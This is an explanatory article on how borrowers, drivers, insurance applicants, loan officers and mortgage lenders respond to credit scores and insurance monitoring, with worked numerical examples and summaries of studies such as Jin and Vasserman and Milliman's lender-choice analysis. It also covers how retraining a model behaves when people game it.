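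But the Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an account of the same research, describes scores that are too low for reliable borrowers. Among 25-year-olds who have never missed a payment and won't miss one later, Black consumers score on average more than 30 points lower than white consumers, a gap about as large as the gain a young person gets from a relative's card.

Both errors can occur together when groups have different rates of missed payments and the score reflects only part of the difference. A lender that raised everyone's score in one group to correct the second error would make the first worse. Removing both errors would require the groups' rates of missed payments to become more alike.

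The first error, in which some groups' scores are too generous, is largest in early adulthood and shrinks as people build up their credit files during their twenties. An extra account also matters most in those years. In the simulation by Avery and colleagues, the average score of people with two or fewer accounts rose from 44.6 to 64.0, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing and a few even lost points. A lender can therefore trust the score of a 45-year-old with fifteen accounts more than that of a 21-year-old with one, whose score is also much easier to raise.

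## Do insurance customers become better risks, or only look like them?

A device that records how someone drives can make them drive better, and it can also attract people who already drove well. Car insurers can separate these effects more easily than most lenders can, because they can remove the device and keep counting the same driver's claims. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, made this comparison using a large US insurer's records of more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. Monitoring programmes were rare then, but one in four US drivers now opts into one, according to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026).

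### How the programme worked

The insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. Those who agreed got an immediate discount, averaging 4.6%, regardless of how they drove. The device tracked mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking, and could beep when it recorded something that would count against the driver. Customers knew which kinds of driving mattered but not the exact formula.

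After 100 to 150 days of monitored driving, the insurer used the driver's score to set a second discount, which averaged about 7% and applied to every later renewal. Some drivers got a surcharge instead. About 27% of drivers dropped out after starting, almost all of them during a two-month grace period when the insurer showed them what discount to expect.

Most customers never agreed to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would have to gain $93 to make up for the loss of privacy, the extra effort and the trouble of deciding, though safer drivers minded monitoring less.

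### Separating safer drivers from safer driving

In the first six months, monitored drivers filed about 14 fewer liability claims per 1,000 people than unmonitored drivers with similar features. (The usual rate was about 50 per 1,000.) To find out how much of this came from more careful driving, the researchers looked at what happened once the device was gone:

effect of monitoring = (claims after − claims during, monitored drivers) − (the same change for unmonitored drivers).

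Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected everybody, such as a bad winter, and leaves nine claims per 1,000. More careful driving therefore explains 64% of the original gap of 14. The two groups still differed by the other five claims without the device, so safer drivers must have been more likely to join.

Those nine claims were equal to 23% of the claims monitored drivers filed afterwards. Drivers used the device for only 142 days on average, and adjusting for a full six months gives the headline figure of 30%. Claims in the two groups moved in parallel in later periods, when nobody was monitored, which supports the comparison.

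Drivers chose whether to be monitored, and those who expected to find careful driving easy may have been keener to join. Jin and Vasserman therefore think the effect would probably be smaller across all drivers.

The 30% also measures how much riskier drivers became after the monitoring device was removed, because the insurer had no records from before they became customers. It would therefore miss any lasting improvement, and the drivers who joined would look safer to begin with than they were. The researchers looked for lasting improvement using past speeding violations and found no clear sign of it.

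Although people drove more carefully than usual while monitored, their scores still predicted risk after monitoring ended. The best-scoring fifth of monitored drivers later filed about 60% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth filed about 40% more.

### What a permanent discount costs

Suppose Dana, a customer of the imaginary car insurer Cedar, has expected claims of $600 a year. While Cedar monitors her driving, she drives more safely, which cuts her expected claims by 30%, to $420 a year. Cedar charges her at a rate of $600 a year during six months of monitoring, then sets a permanent price. For simplicity, claims are Cedar's only cost.

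| Cedar's policy after the first six months | Price per year | Expected claims per year | Cedar's yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent discount, and Dana returns to her old habits | $420 | $600 | −$180 |
| Permanent discount, and half the improvement lasts | $420 | $510 | −$90 |
| Price based on what similar drivers claim after monitoring | $600 | $600 | $0 |
| Continuous monitoring | $420 | $420 | $0, before the cost of monitoring |

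Cedar gains $90 in the first six months because Dana has fewer accidents. If Cedar then gives her the permanent discount and she returns to her old habits, it loses that $90 within six months and is $810 behind after five years.

The third policy avoids the loss and resembles what the real insurer did. Jin and Vasserman explain that the renewal discount corresponds to the claims drivers file when they aren't monitored. Dana still has a reason to be careful during monitoring, because a good score makes her look like a driver who is always safe. If monitoring reduces every driver's claims by 30%, Cedar can divide each driver's monitored claims by 0.7 to find what they would be without monitoring.

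Continuous monitoring is the only one of these policies that keeps preventing accidents. Dana would pay $180 a year less, and her claims would stay $180 lower. But Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring costs the insurer $35 per driver, on top of the $93 the average customer would want for being monitored. If every six months of monitoring cost as much as the first, a year would cost $256, more than the $180 in claims it prevented. Phone apps are probably cheaper than devices, and people may get used to being watched. The calculation also leaves out the injuries and inconvenience that insurance doesn't cover. Carrier Management (2021) reported that insurers that had used short monitoring periods were starting to offer continuous monitoring.

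### Do drivers stay careful?

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, studied a US insurer that gave monitored customers discounts averaging 12% for as long as they stayed. Over six months, their daily number of hard brakes fell by 21% on average. Drivers improved more in states where insurance typically cost more, which suggests that they responded to money as well as feedback. In the published version, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, negative feedback was also associated with greater improvement.

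The driving data began when the device was installed and ended when the customer returned it, so they can't show how people drove before or afterwards. An insurer offering a permanent discount needs to know both. Hard braking is also only an input used to predict risk. A fall in it could mean that drivers were leaving a longer gap behind the car in front, or that they were reluctant to brake hard even when it was necessary.

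In a survey described in the Insurance Research Council's *Telematics Programs Prompt Changes in Driving Behavior* (2020), 80% of participants said they had changed how they drove during a monitoring programme, but 42% of those said they now drove much as they had before. By their own account, fewer than half of all participants had made any lasting change.

*A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (Ebert, McDonald and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. A phone app recorded how 1,449 US drivers drove for six weeks, after which the researchers randomly divided them into four groups. For the next 12 weeks, three groups received weekly feedback and could earn up to $100 for safe driving, while the fourth was only observed. Compared with the fourth group, the others reduced speeding by 11% to 13%, hard braking by 16% to 21% and rapid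 acceleration by 16% to 25%.

The app kept recording for six weeks after the feedback and the chance to earn money ended. Drivers who had received feedback still spent less time speeding, 2.0 to 2.1 minutes per hour compared with 2.4 in the observed group. They also braked hard less often, 7.5 to 8.0 times per 100 miles compared with 9.2, but that difference was statistically clear in only one of the three groups.

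These results show that careful driving can continue for at least six weeks after the payments stop, but because everyone still had the app, they don't show that it can continue without monitoring. Even in the group that was only observed, 53% said the programme had helped them drive more safely. The continued monitoring may be why the trial seems more encouraging than the insurer's data, where claims rose once the device was gone.

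The trial also doesn't show fewer crashes. About 5.2% of drivers reported a crash in the previous 18 weeks, whether or not they had received feedback. That period includes six weeks before the feedback began, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest difference. Penn Medicine, where the researchers work, says a similar programme could prevent 300,000 crashes a year if every US driver joined. That would be about 5% of the national total, much less than the 30% reduction in claims that Jin and Vasserman found among volunteers.

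The design of the score also affected which habits people changed. Handheld phone use did not fall in any group, although it raises the odds of a crash by two to 12 times. At the start, drivers handled their phones for 6.3% of driving time and scored an average of 93 out of 100 for phone use. They were speeding for 4.0% of the time but scored an average of 71 for speeding. Only about a quarter of those given feedback tried to improve their phone use, probably because the app was already giving them high scores for it.

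If monitoring prevents crashes, national accident records might show it. Reimers and Shiller (2019), in *The Impacts of Telematics on Competition and Consumer Behavior in Insurance*, compared states and insurers as monitoring programmes spread, and found a meaningful effect on fatal accidents. But Jin and Vasserman say the public filings used to date these programmes can be wrong. For the insurer they studied, the filings gave a start date up to four years too early in some states. They also cite an estimate that monitoring covered less than 4% of the market in 2014. If those drivers had 30% fewer accidents, the total would fall by only about 1.2%, which would be hard to separate from the effects of other changes on the roads.

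### When the riskiest drivers change most

Cedar's method of dividing everyone's claims while monitored by 0.7 works only if everyone improves in the same proportion. Lee, Li and Liu (2025), in *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification*, tested this in a year-long randomised experiment with an insurance company and a large Asian car rental firm. Drivers reduced harsh driving while monitored, and initially riskier drivers changed more.

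Suppose Cedar also insures Eli, whose expected claims are $300 a year and fall by only 10% under monitoring, to $270. Cedar knows that claims are lower with monitoring than without it, but it applies the same average correction to both drivers.

| | Usual claims | Claims while watched | Price with an average correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $600 | $420 | $548 |
| Eli | $300 | $270 | $352 |

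Cedar's total is right, but it undercharges Dana by $52 and overcharges Eli by the same amount. A rival could then attract Eli with a lower price and leave Cedar with Dana. The real gap between the two drivers is $300, but it shrinks to $150 while Cedar monitors them, so Cedar should double the difference it finds in the monitoring data.

This kind of error can be large. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* finds that ignoring the link between drivers' risk and how much they improve could more than double the share put in the wrong category. In that case, monitoring data worked less well than the ordinary customer profiles they were meant to improve on. Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot study to measure how much different kinds of drivers change before using the drivers' scores.

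After the device was switched off, most drivers kept some of their careful habits, but some drove more riskily than they had before the programme. The researchers attribute the riskier driving to crowding out, in which an outside incentive weakens a person's own reasons for doing something. For those drivers, even a discount based on their driving before the programme would be too generous.

### Who gains from the data

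Jin and Vasserman also built a model of how drivers choose insurers, cover and monitoring, and used it to simulate the market with and without the programme. Monitoring made consumers better off by $11.60 per driver per year, averaged over all drivers in the market. On the same basis, the insurer's profit rose by $7.90 and its competitors lost $6.20, so the total gain was $13.30. Without the safer driving, the total gain would have been $4.80.

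Jin and Vasserman found that many safe drivers disliked monitoring enough to stay out. The insurer also couldn't charge unmonitored customers much more without losing them to competitors. Otherwise, the price for unmonitored customers might have kept rising as safe drivers left the group, until nearly everyone joined the monitoring programme.

The researchers then simulated the prices that would earn the insurer the most money, and a rule requiring it to share monitoring data with competitors. The gains below are per driver per year, compared with the insurer's actual prices.

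| | Actual prices | Most profitable prices | Data shared with competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for joining | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of the whole market monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Extra gain to consumers | – | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Extra total gain | – | $8.40 | $2.90 |

The insurer would profit most by paying people much more to join and recovering the money through smaller discounts at renewal. It could do this because other insurers wouldn't know which of its customers were safe. If competitors could see the scores, they would offer the safe customers better prices, so the insurer would have less reason to pay for the data.

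Sharing the data therefore looks better than what the insurer was doing, but worse than what it could have done. Jin and Vasserman suggest treating the data like a patented invention, which the insurer would use exclusively for a short time and then share. They assume that competitors have no monitoring programmes. That was roughly true when the programme began, but every major US car insurer now has one, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply today.

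### Drivers who did not know

Some insurers have used driving data from people who never knowingly joined a programme. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection regulator, accused General Motors of selling such data without clear consent. GM offered its Smart Driver feature as a way for people to assess their own driving, but some drivers did not know they had been signed up. According to the FTC, the company recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night trips, and sold the data to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices and refuse cover.

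In January 2026 the FTC finalised an order that bans GM from giving such data to these agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' consent before collecting data from their cars, with a few exceptions. In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle a case brought by 36 states (Smalley, 2026, *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data*). In a similar case, Texas has sued Allstate, alleging that the insurer and its subsidiary Arity secretly collected location data from more than 45 million people through software hidden in phone apps (Claims Journal, 2025).

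Secretly collected data can be better for prediction. Dana has no reason to drive more carefully than usual if she doesn't know that an insurer will see her driving, so the data would reflect her usual driving, which costs $600 a year, not $420. The insurer would also have data on the kinds of people who don't volunteer.

But secrecy removes the main benefit of monitoring. Drivers who don't know that hard braking affects their premium have no financial reason to brake more gently, and in Jin and Vasserman's simulation safer driving produced 64% of the total gain. Drivers who value their privacy also can't refuse monitoring they don't know about. Secrecy helps prediction only until drivers find out, as many GM owners did when their premiums went up.

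### False answers on an application

Monitoring changes how people drive, but an applicant can also lower the price by giving a false answer. This is pure gaming.

Car insurers generally multiply a base price by separate factors for the driver, vehicle, location and so on. Suppose Cedar charges $1,000 in a quiet town and uses a factor of 1.3 for a nearby city. A driver who lives in the city but gives her parents' address in the town pays $1,000 instead of $1,300. Unless Cedar detects this, people who really live in the town will eventually pay more.

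Checking customers' information makes it harder for them to look like better risks than they are. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied checked information about drivers, vehicles and locations against public and industry databases. A database can confirm that someone is linked to an address, but it may not show where the car spends most nights.

Annual mileage is harder to check on an application because it is a forecast. Someone who forecasts 8,000 miles and drives 12,000 may have lied, or may have changed jobs. A monitoring device removes the doubt by measuring the distance. In the study by Soleymanian and colleagues, hard braking fell over six months of monitoring, but mileage did not. It is easy to understate mileage on an application, but people seem to find it hard to drive less, perhaps because they still have to get to work. An insurer can therefore safely give more weight to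 mileage once it measures it.

### Life insurance without medical tests

Life insurers have traditionally asked many applicants for blood and urine samples. Laboratories can test these for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, so smokers gain little by claiming not to smoke. Many insurers now skip the samples for some applicants and rely on a model that uses their answers, prescription records and other databases. These applicants get a faster decision, and the insurers save the cost of the tests.

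Suppose Dogwood, an imaginary life insurer, has 1,000 applicants. The 900 non-smokers have expected claims of $300 a year each, and the 100 smokers have expected claims of $900. Testing everyone for smoking costs $80 a person. When Dogwood drops the tests, 40 of the smokers say they don't smoke and get the lower price.

Dogwood saves $80,000 once but loses $24,000 a year, so the saving is gone in the fourth year of policies that may last for 20. If it raises the non-smokers' price to cover the loss, each honest non-smoker pays about $26 more a year. If other insurers still test, another 100 smokers might come to Dogwood to avoid being tested. If they all lied too, the yearly loss would rise to $84,000.

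Dogwood's model could have looked excellent before it went into use. Past applicants expected a test, so nearly all of them told the truth about smoking, and their answers predicted the test results very well. Dropping the test removes the reason for telling the truth. The old data can't show how many people will lie, and death claims may not reveal it for many years.

Dogwood could find out sooner by testing a random tenth of the applicants the model would have accepted without a test. This would cost about $8,000 and catch about four of the 40 false answers. Four cases would give only a rough estimate, but a larger insurer could measure the problem well. Testing a few people at random also does much less harm than randomly charging some borrowers a higher interest rate.

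Random tests deter lying only if people who are caught end up worse off than if they had told the truth. If Dogwood just charges them the smoker's price, a smoker has nothing to lose by lying and a 90% chance of saving $600 a year. Refusing to insure anyone it caught lying would be a stronger deterrent. US life insurers can usually also challenge a policy over a false answer during its first two years, but most deaths from smoking happen much later.

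Prescription records are harder to falsify than answers on a form, but applicants can still influence what they contain. Someone who suspects a heart problem could put off seeing a doctor until after buying life insurance. Their record would show no heart medication, and the delay in treatment would make an early death more likely.

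## What happens when lenders and brokers can influence the score?

Lenders, brokers or loan officers usually order an applicant's score or enter the facts behind it. They handle many applications, so they learn what raises a score much faster than someone who borrows once every few years. Many earn money on each approved loan and lose little if the borrower defaults.

US mortgage lenders can now get a borrower a better score by choosing which of two scores to use, even if none of the borrower's features change.

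### From one score to a choice of two

US lenders sell many of their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee the loans and package them for investors. The two companies charge an upfront fee that is lower for borrowers with higher credit scores. If a borrower defaults, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac generally bears the loss, not the lender.

For almost 20 years, the companies accepted only an old version of the FICO score, known as Classic FICO. In October 2022 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), approved two newer scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. Under FHFA's 2022 plan, lenders would eventually have had to submit both new scores with every loan, so they could not have chosen between them. Guidance from that period ruled out lender choice altogether, according to National Mortgage News' *FHFA VantageScore savings sized up, FICO expands in mortgage*.

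The agency changed its policy on July 8, 2025 (Fannie Mae, *VantageScore 4.0 Credit Model Updates*, 2025), announcing that lenders could use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. FHFA's *VantageScore 4.0 Implementation FAQ* explains that lenders may choose loan by loan but can submit only one score for each.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore loans from a small group of approved lenders in April 2026. In September the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) removed a cap of 50 lenders and opened the policy to all lenders, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FHFA Opens VantageScore To All GSE Lenders, Eyes Credit Report Overhaul* (2026). *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement* (Baynes, 2026) covers the latest step, on November 24. The plan is to pilot FICO 10T in December 2027, begin a limited rollout in April 2028,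 and move to general use in September 2028, when Classic FICO would retire. Lenders would then choose between FICO 10T and VantageScore.

Lenders have taken up the option quickly. VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages rose from 5% in September to more than 20% in October, according to company figures reported in *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026). The company had earlier claimed a share of more than 9% for May to August, which is hard to reconcile with the September figure.

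### What the choice is worth

Suppose a borrower has a Classic FICO score of 710 and a VantageScore of 745, and wants to borrow $400,000 to buy a $500,000 home. With the FICO score, the fee is 1.375% of the loan, or $5,500.

The saving from switching to VantageScore depends on how Fannie Mae compares the two scales. In early September, Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) set each VantageScore band 20 points above the FICO band with the same fee, so a VantageScore of 745 carried the same $5,000 fee as a FICO score of 725. At the end of the month, FHFA director Bill Pulte announced that VantageScore would use the existing FICO grid, in a post quoted by Mortgage News Daily's *eNote, Non-Agency, Spec Pay-Up, Processing, Hedging Tools; UAD 3.6 Paused* (2026). On that grid, a score of 745 from either model costs $3,500, so switching to VantageScore now saves $2,000 on this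 loan.

A lender can choose the higher of two approved scores without breaking any rule, whereas falsifying the borrower's income would be fraud. It can then pass the saving on to win the customer.

### Why the higher of two scores is too high

Suppose a borrower's true quality, expressed as a score, is 700. Two models each measure it with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 30 points, so about two thirds of scores fall between 670 and 730. Either score is right on average if the lender always uses the same model. But if the errors are *a* and *b*, the error in the higher score is

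max(*a*, *b*) = (*a* + *b*)/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2.

The first term averages zero. The second is half the gap between the two scores, which is never negative. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the average overstatement is

σ × √((1 − ρ)/π).

If the models' errors are independent, the overstatement is 30 × 0.564, or about 17 points. It is smaller when the models tend to make the same mistakes and larger when there are more scores to pick from.

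| Correlation between errors | Overstatement, higher of two scores | Overstatement, highest of three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 points | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 12 points | 18 points |
| 0.8 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bias would appear even if both models were good, and even if VantageScore were much more accurate than Classic FICO, as long as the two sometimes disagreed.

If every lender always took the higher score, Fannie Mae could subtract 17 points from everybody. The corrected score would actually be better than either model alone, with a standard error of about 25 points instead of 30, because the higher of two scores contains some information about both. (Averaging the two would do better still, at about 21.)

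As with borrowers' gaming, subtracting a constant works only when everyone's score is inflated equally, so the correction fails when lenders behave differently from one another. If half of them compare both scores and the other half buy only one, the average overstatement is about 8.5 points. Subtracting it leaves scores 8.5 points too high for borrowers at the first kind of lender and 8.5 points too low for those at the second.

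### What 45 million old mortgages suggest

Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), three analysts at the actuarial firm Milliman, estimated the size of the problem in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*. They used 45.2 million mortgages made between 2013 and 2023, for which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published both scores. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind, and assumed that every lender would have had both scores and submitted the higher one.

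| Score band | Default rate, by Classic FICO | Default rate, by VantageScore 4.0 | Default rate, by the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 640 | 13.6% | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| 680 to 699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 720 to 739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 780 and above | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| All loans | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Default rates within a band rise by about 30% on average, although the loans, the borrowers and the total number of defaults are the same in every column and only the band labels change. In the 680 to 699 band, about 1.8 million loans move up to higher bands, and 5.5% of those defaulted. About 625,000 move in from lower bands, with a default rate of 9.3%. The band loses its best loans and gains loans that are worse than its old average, and the same happens all the way up the scale.

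Most of the increase in the top band occurs because VantageScore gives more loans a high score. It puts 22 million loans at 780 or above, compared with 16.6 million for Classic FICO, so that band would look riskier even if every lender used only VantageScore. In the middle bands, the two scores have nearly identical default rates, so the increase there comes from choosing between them.

The second score does add information. Borrowers with a FICO score below 640 but a VantageScore between 680 and 699 defaulted 10.2% of the time, compared with averages of 13.6% in the lower band and 7.1% in the higher one. A lender who picks the VantageScore therefore stops overestimating these borrowers' risk but starts underestimating it.

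Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would also collect less money for the same risk if lenders could choose which of two scores to use. Glowacki and colleagues cite an American Enterprise Institute estimate that this choice would cut the fees the two companies collect by 10% to 13%. The companies would have to raise fees for all borrowers to make up the difference. Borrowers whose two scores match would then pay more, while those whose scores differ would gain.

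The 20-point offset in early September would have dealt with some of this. On average the loans scored 755 on Classic FICO, 765 on VantageScore and 775 on the higher of the two, so a typical borrower's two scores were about 30 points apart. Choosing the higher score instead of Classic FICO therefore added 20 points on average. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the offset would have cut that gain to about 10 points, but the single grid restores the full 20.

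Glowacki and colleagues acknowledge limits to the estimate. Their data start after the 2008 financial crisis and include only loans that lenders had approved using Classic FICO, so they omit people who would qualify only under VantageScore. The 30% figure also assumes that every lender always chooses the higher score, which makes it closer to an upper limit than a forecast for a given set of borrowers.

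In *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk*, published by Milliman in July 2026, Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana (2026) used newly released historical FICO 10T scores to examine how defaults in each score band would change once lenders have FICO 10T as a third option, and again once Classic FICO is gone. They also measured how far apart a single borrower's scores tend to be, which determines the bias. The bias could shrink if the choice narrows to FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, because models built on the same data are more likely to make the same mistakes. In Shapefin's *FICO Score 10T Demonstrated as Most Predictive Mortgage Credit Score*, a FICO executive says that the two scores use the same rental, utility and trended data.

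### Who says what, and what they sell

The 2025 lender-choice paper names no sponsor. FICO paid Milliman for a separate study, published in May 2026, which found FICO 10T the most predictive of the scores. That payment gives Milliman a commercial tie to one side of the dispute, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of picking the higher score. VantageScore's *Milliman Misleads* (2026) criticizes the May study for using a score from one credit bureau when lenders must use the middle of three. This criticism doesn't apply to the 2025 paper, which uses the middle score.

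VantageScore responded to concerns about lender choice in *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026). Its chief data scientist, Andrada Pacheco, argues that a borrower's risk is the same whichever model a lender uses, so choice cannot make a mortgage riskier. That is correct, and Milliman's table shows the same 3.3% default rate in every column. But Fannie Mae sets its fees by score band, and lender choice changes the risk within each band.

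Pacheco also says that two models should be compared by calibrating them, which means matching scores that have the same default rate. Calibration would remove the difference between the scales but not the bias from choosing between scores, because even two perfectly matched models rate some individuals differently. Glowacki and colleagues repeated their analysis with the matching ranges that VantageScore proposes and reached the same conclusion.

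The three credit bureaus own VantageScore and gain sales if lenders leave FICO. They also distribute FICO's scores and sell the credit reports used to calculate both companies' scores. FICO is defending a former monopoly, which VantageScore says FICO used to raise mortgage score prices by more than 1,000%.

FICO's *Statement on FHFA's Interim Lender Choice Policy* warns of adverse selection and gaming. It points out that car and credit card lenders, who keep the risk, mostly choose FICO, whereas mortgage lenders who sell their loans have no such reason to want the most accurate score. FICO's long dominance could also explain why car and credit card lenders choose it. The point about who bears the loss is stronger, and it would apply equally if FICO's own new score were the more generous one.

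FHFA doesn't sell a score, but it has presented the policy as a way to lower costs for homebuyers. In its 2025 FAQ, it said that newer models predict default better and promised "appropriate risk mitigants" for loan-by-loan choice of score. Hollier and Ivey (2026) report in *Short Takes* that by April 2026 Pulte was dismissing concerns about adverse selection. The separate fee grid, which looked like one of the promised safeguards, was gone within weeks.

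### Too early to see in the defaults

No default data yet show whether lender choice has had the effect Milliman predicts. The oldest loans made under the policy are about seven months old, and a borrower has to miss several payments to fall 90 days behind. The single grid, which gives lenders the most reason to choose, has existed only since the end of September.

How lenders behave is also uncertain. Some may buy only VantageScore, which the bureaus have priced at about $1, and a lender with one score can't pick the higher of two. But in the example above, a second score could save the borrower $2,000. The two biggest early adopters were using both models in the summer. Finkelstein (2026), in *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*, reports that on August 14 more than 30% of the loans each of them sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a VantageScore. We would expect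 this mix if the lenders were choosing the higher score for each loan, but also if they were switching to VantageScore gradually.

Researchers will eventually be able to look for signs that lenders submit whichever score is more favourable. Freddie Mac's *Purchase and Securitization of VantageScore® 4.0 Loans* (2026) says that Freddie Mac will tell investors which model scored each loan. If lenders are choosing the more favourable score, new loans with a VantageScore of 700 should default more often than comparable older loans that would have scored 700 on VantageScore, and new FICO loans should default more often than comparable older ones. A recession could produce the same pattern. The best evidence would be the score that the lender left out, but lenders submit only one.

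Pulte is also considering letting lenders use reports from two bureaus, or even one, instead of three. Bank of America Securities says that using two raises borrowers' scores under either model (Finkelstein, 2026, *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up*). If lenders could also pick which bureau to use, they could take the best of several scores from a single model.

### Loan officers who try again

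An intermediary can also change the facts that go into a score. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied more than 240,000 loan applications at a major European bank. The bank decided each one purely on a rating a computer calculated from recorded facts. Loan officers had no discretion over the decision, but they entered those facts, and the bank rewarded them for the volume of loans they made. If an application failed, an officer could alter an entry and run the rating again.

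Officers made more attempts on applications that had failed at first, especially those close to the cut-off. When the bank changed the cut-off, officers made the extra attempts on applications near the new one. Some of the changes must have been honest corrections, such as adding a source of income that the customer had forgotten. But loans that took more attempts defaulted more often than others with the same final rating, which suggests that other changes were not honest and made the rating less accurate.

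This manipulation undermines the strict cut-off that strategic classification recommends. Birch's cut-off of 640 kept out the bad risks, who start below 600, only because applicants had to pay for each extra point. An officer can raise a score by retyping a number, which costs almost nothing and is as easy to do for a bad risk as for a good one.

Suppose Birch's applicants do nothing to change their own scores, but half of them deal with an officer who will add as many as 60 points to get a loan approved. The other half have honest officers.

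| Cut-off | Bad risks approved | Good risks refused | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 630 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 660 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Raising the cut-off only shifts the harm from Birch to the customers of honest officers. To make fewer mistakes, Birch has to stop the retyping. It could record every attempt and check the changed entries against documents, or stop paying officers for loans that soon default.

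### Assets just above a round number

Mortgage applications show signs of similar behaviour. *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance* (Garmaise, 2015) examined the personal assets that US mortgage applicants reported. If applicants are honest, about as many should report assets just above a round figure such as $100,000 as just below it. The study found significantly more just above these figures.

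Borrowers who reported assets just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to become delinquent, in a sample where the average delinquency rate was 20%. The gap was larger where the lender had not verified the assets. A few thousand dollars of real wealth could not make that much difference, and more wealth should make borrowers safer. Someone had probably inflated the figure to get it over the threshold, and people who do that may be short of money or careless about other facts on the form.

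When many applicants land just above a threshold, a lender can't tell from that pattern alone who exaggerated. A borrower may have rounded up a number, or a broker may have said which number would help. The two cases call for different remedies, because a lender deals with each borrower once but can stop doing business with a broker whose clients keep landing just above the threshold.

Garmaise suggests that lenders use such clues to assess risk. A clue might not stay useful for long if it were part of a published scoring rule, because a broker who learned that $101,000 looked suspicious could write $107,400 instead.

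### Which view expects an intermediary?

Strategic classification describes the behaviour of intermediaries better than that of borrowers. Loan officers can see whether an application passes and, if it doesn't, try again immediately until it does, which is close to the perfect best response that the theory assumes. But the standard model also assumes that the person being scored bears the costs and gets the rewards. A lender that picks between FICO and VantageScore is choosing the scoring rule, while the borrower's features stay the same.

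In performative prediction, the distribution map describes how deploying a model changes the data. It would include a rise in defaults at each score after Fannie Mae adopted the single grid, but Fannie Mae couldn't tell from it whether to change its fees, its rules for submitting scores or the lenders it buys from.

Causal scoring offers little protection against officers who falsify data or lenders who choose between scores. An officer can falsify a true cause, such as income, as easily as any other fact. Two scores that used only true causes would still measure those causes with different errors, so a lender could still choose between them.

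Insurance economics comes closest to explaining this, because it starts from who knows more and who pays for the loss. Its usual model has to be changed, though, because here the lender does the selecting instead of the customer. The borrower may not know that there are two scores, and the lender doesn't need to know whether the borrower will repay, only which score is higher. An opinion piece in HousingWire describes this as a financial option that the guarantors have given away, and an option costs the party that grants it.

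Economists had already seen intermediaries make a default model unreliable when lenders began selling loans they had previously kept. Insurers usually have difficulty learning what others know privately, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could see what the lender sees by asking for both scores, as the 2022 plan would have required.

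## Does retraining on new data correct the model?

The usual response to changing behaviour is to retrain the model on new data. Researchers in performative prediction have proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model. Researchers in strategic classification prefer to predict how people will respond before deploying a model. The two approaches give very different results for some populations.

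### A simulation in which retraining never settles

Björkegren and colleagues, who ran the phone experiment in Kenya, also simulated a designer who scores 10,000 people on three features. Before anyone games the rule, the first feature is by far the best predictor, but it is also the easiest to change. The second is twice as hard to change, and the third four times as hard. A random half of the people can change any feature ten times as easily as the other half. In each round, everyone knows the scoring rule and responds in the way that benefits them most. The designer then refits the rule on that round's data.

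| Rule | Weights on the three features | Average squared error on the data used to fit it | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Second fit | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Third fit | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Fourth fit | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.89 | 1,488 |
| 1,001st fit | 3.54, −0.52, 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| 1,002nd fit | 0.30, 2.60, −2.16 | 1.57 | 1,101 |
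| Rule that anticipates gaming | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

A designer who gave everyone the same score would have an error of about 10. Every refitted rule in the table has a far larger error, although each looked accurate when the designer fitted it.

The rules alternate because people raise the first feature in response to the first rule. The feature's natural values have a standard deviation of 1, but people who find gaming easy raise it by about 30 and everyone else raises it by about 3. In the new data, the feature therefore mostly reflects how easily people can game it. In this simulation, that ease is unrelated to the outcome, so the second fit gives the feature almost no weight.

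People barely changed the other two features in the first round because they carried so little weight. Their natural values are correlated with the first feature, so together they can substitute for it, and the second fit gives them large weights. People then game those two and leave the first alone. Each fit favours the features that people were not gaming under the previous rule, so the third gives the first feature a large weight again.

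The rule that anticipates gaming keeps all the weights small, so it fits the old data much worse than the first rule does.

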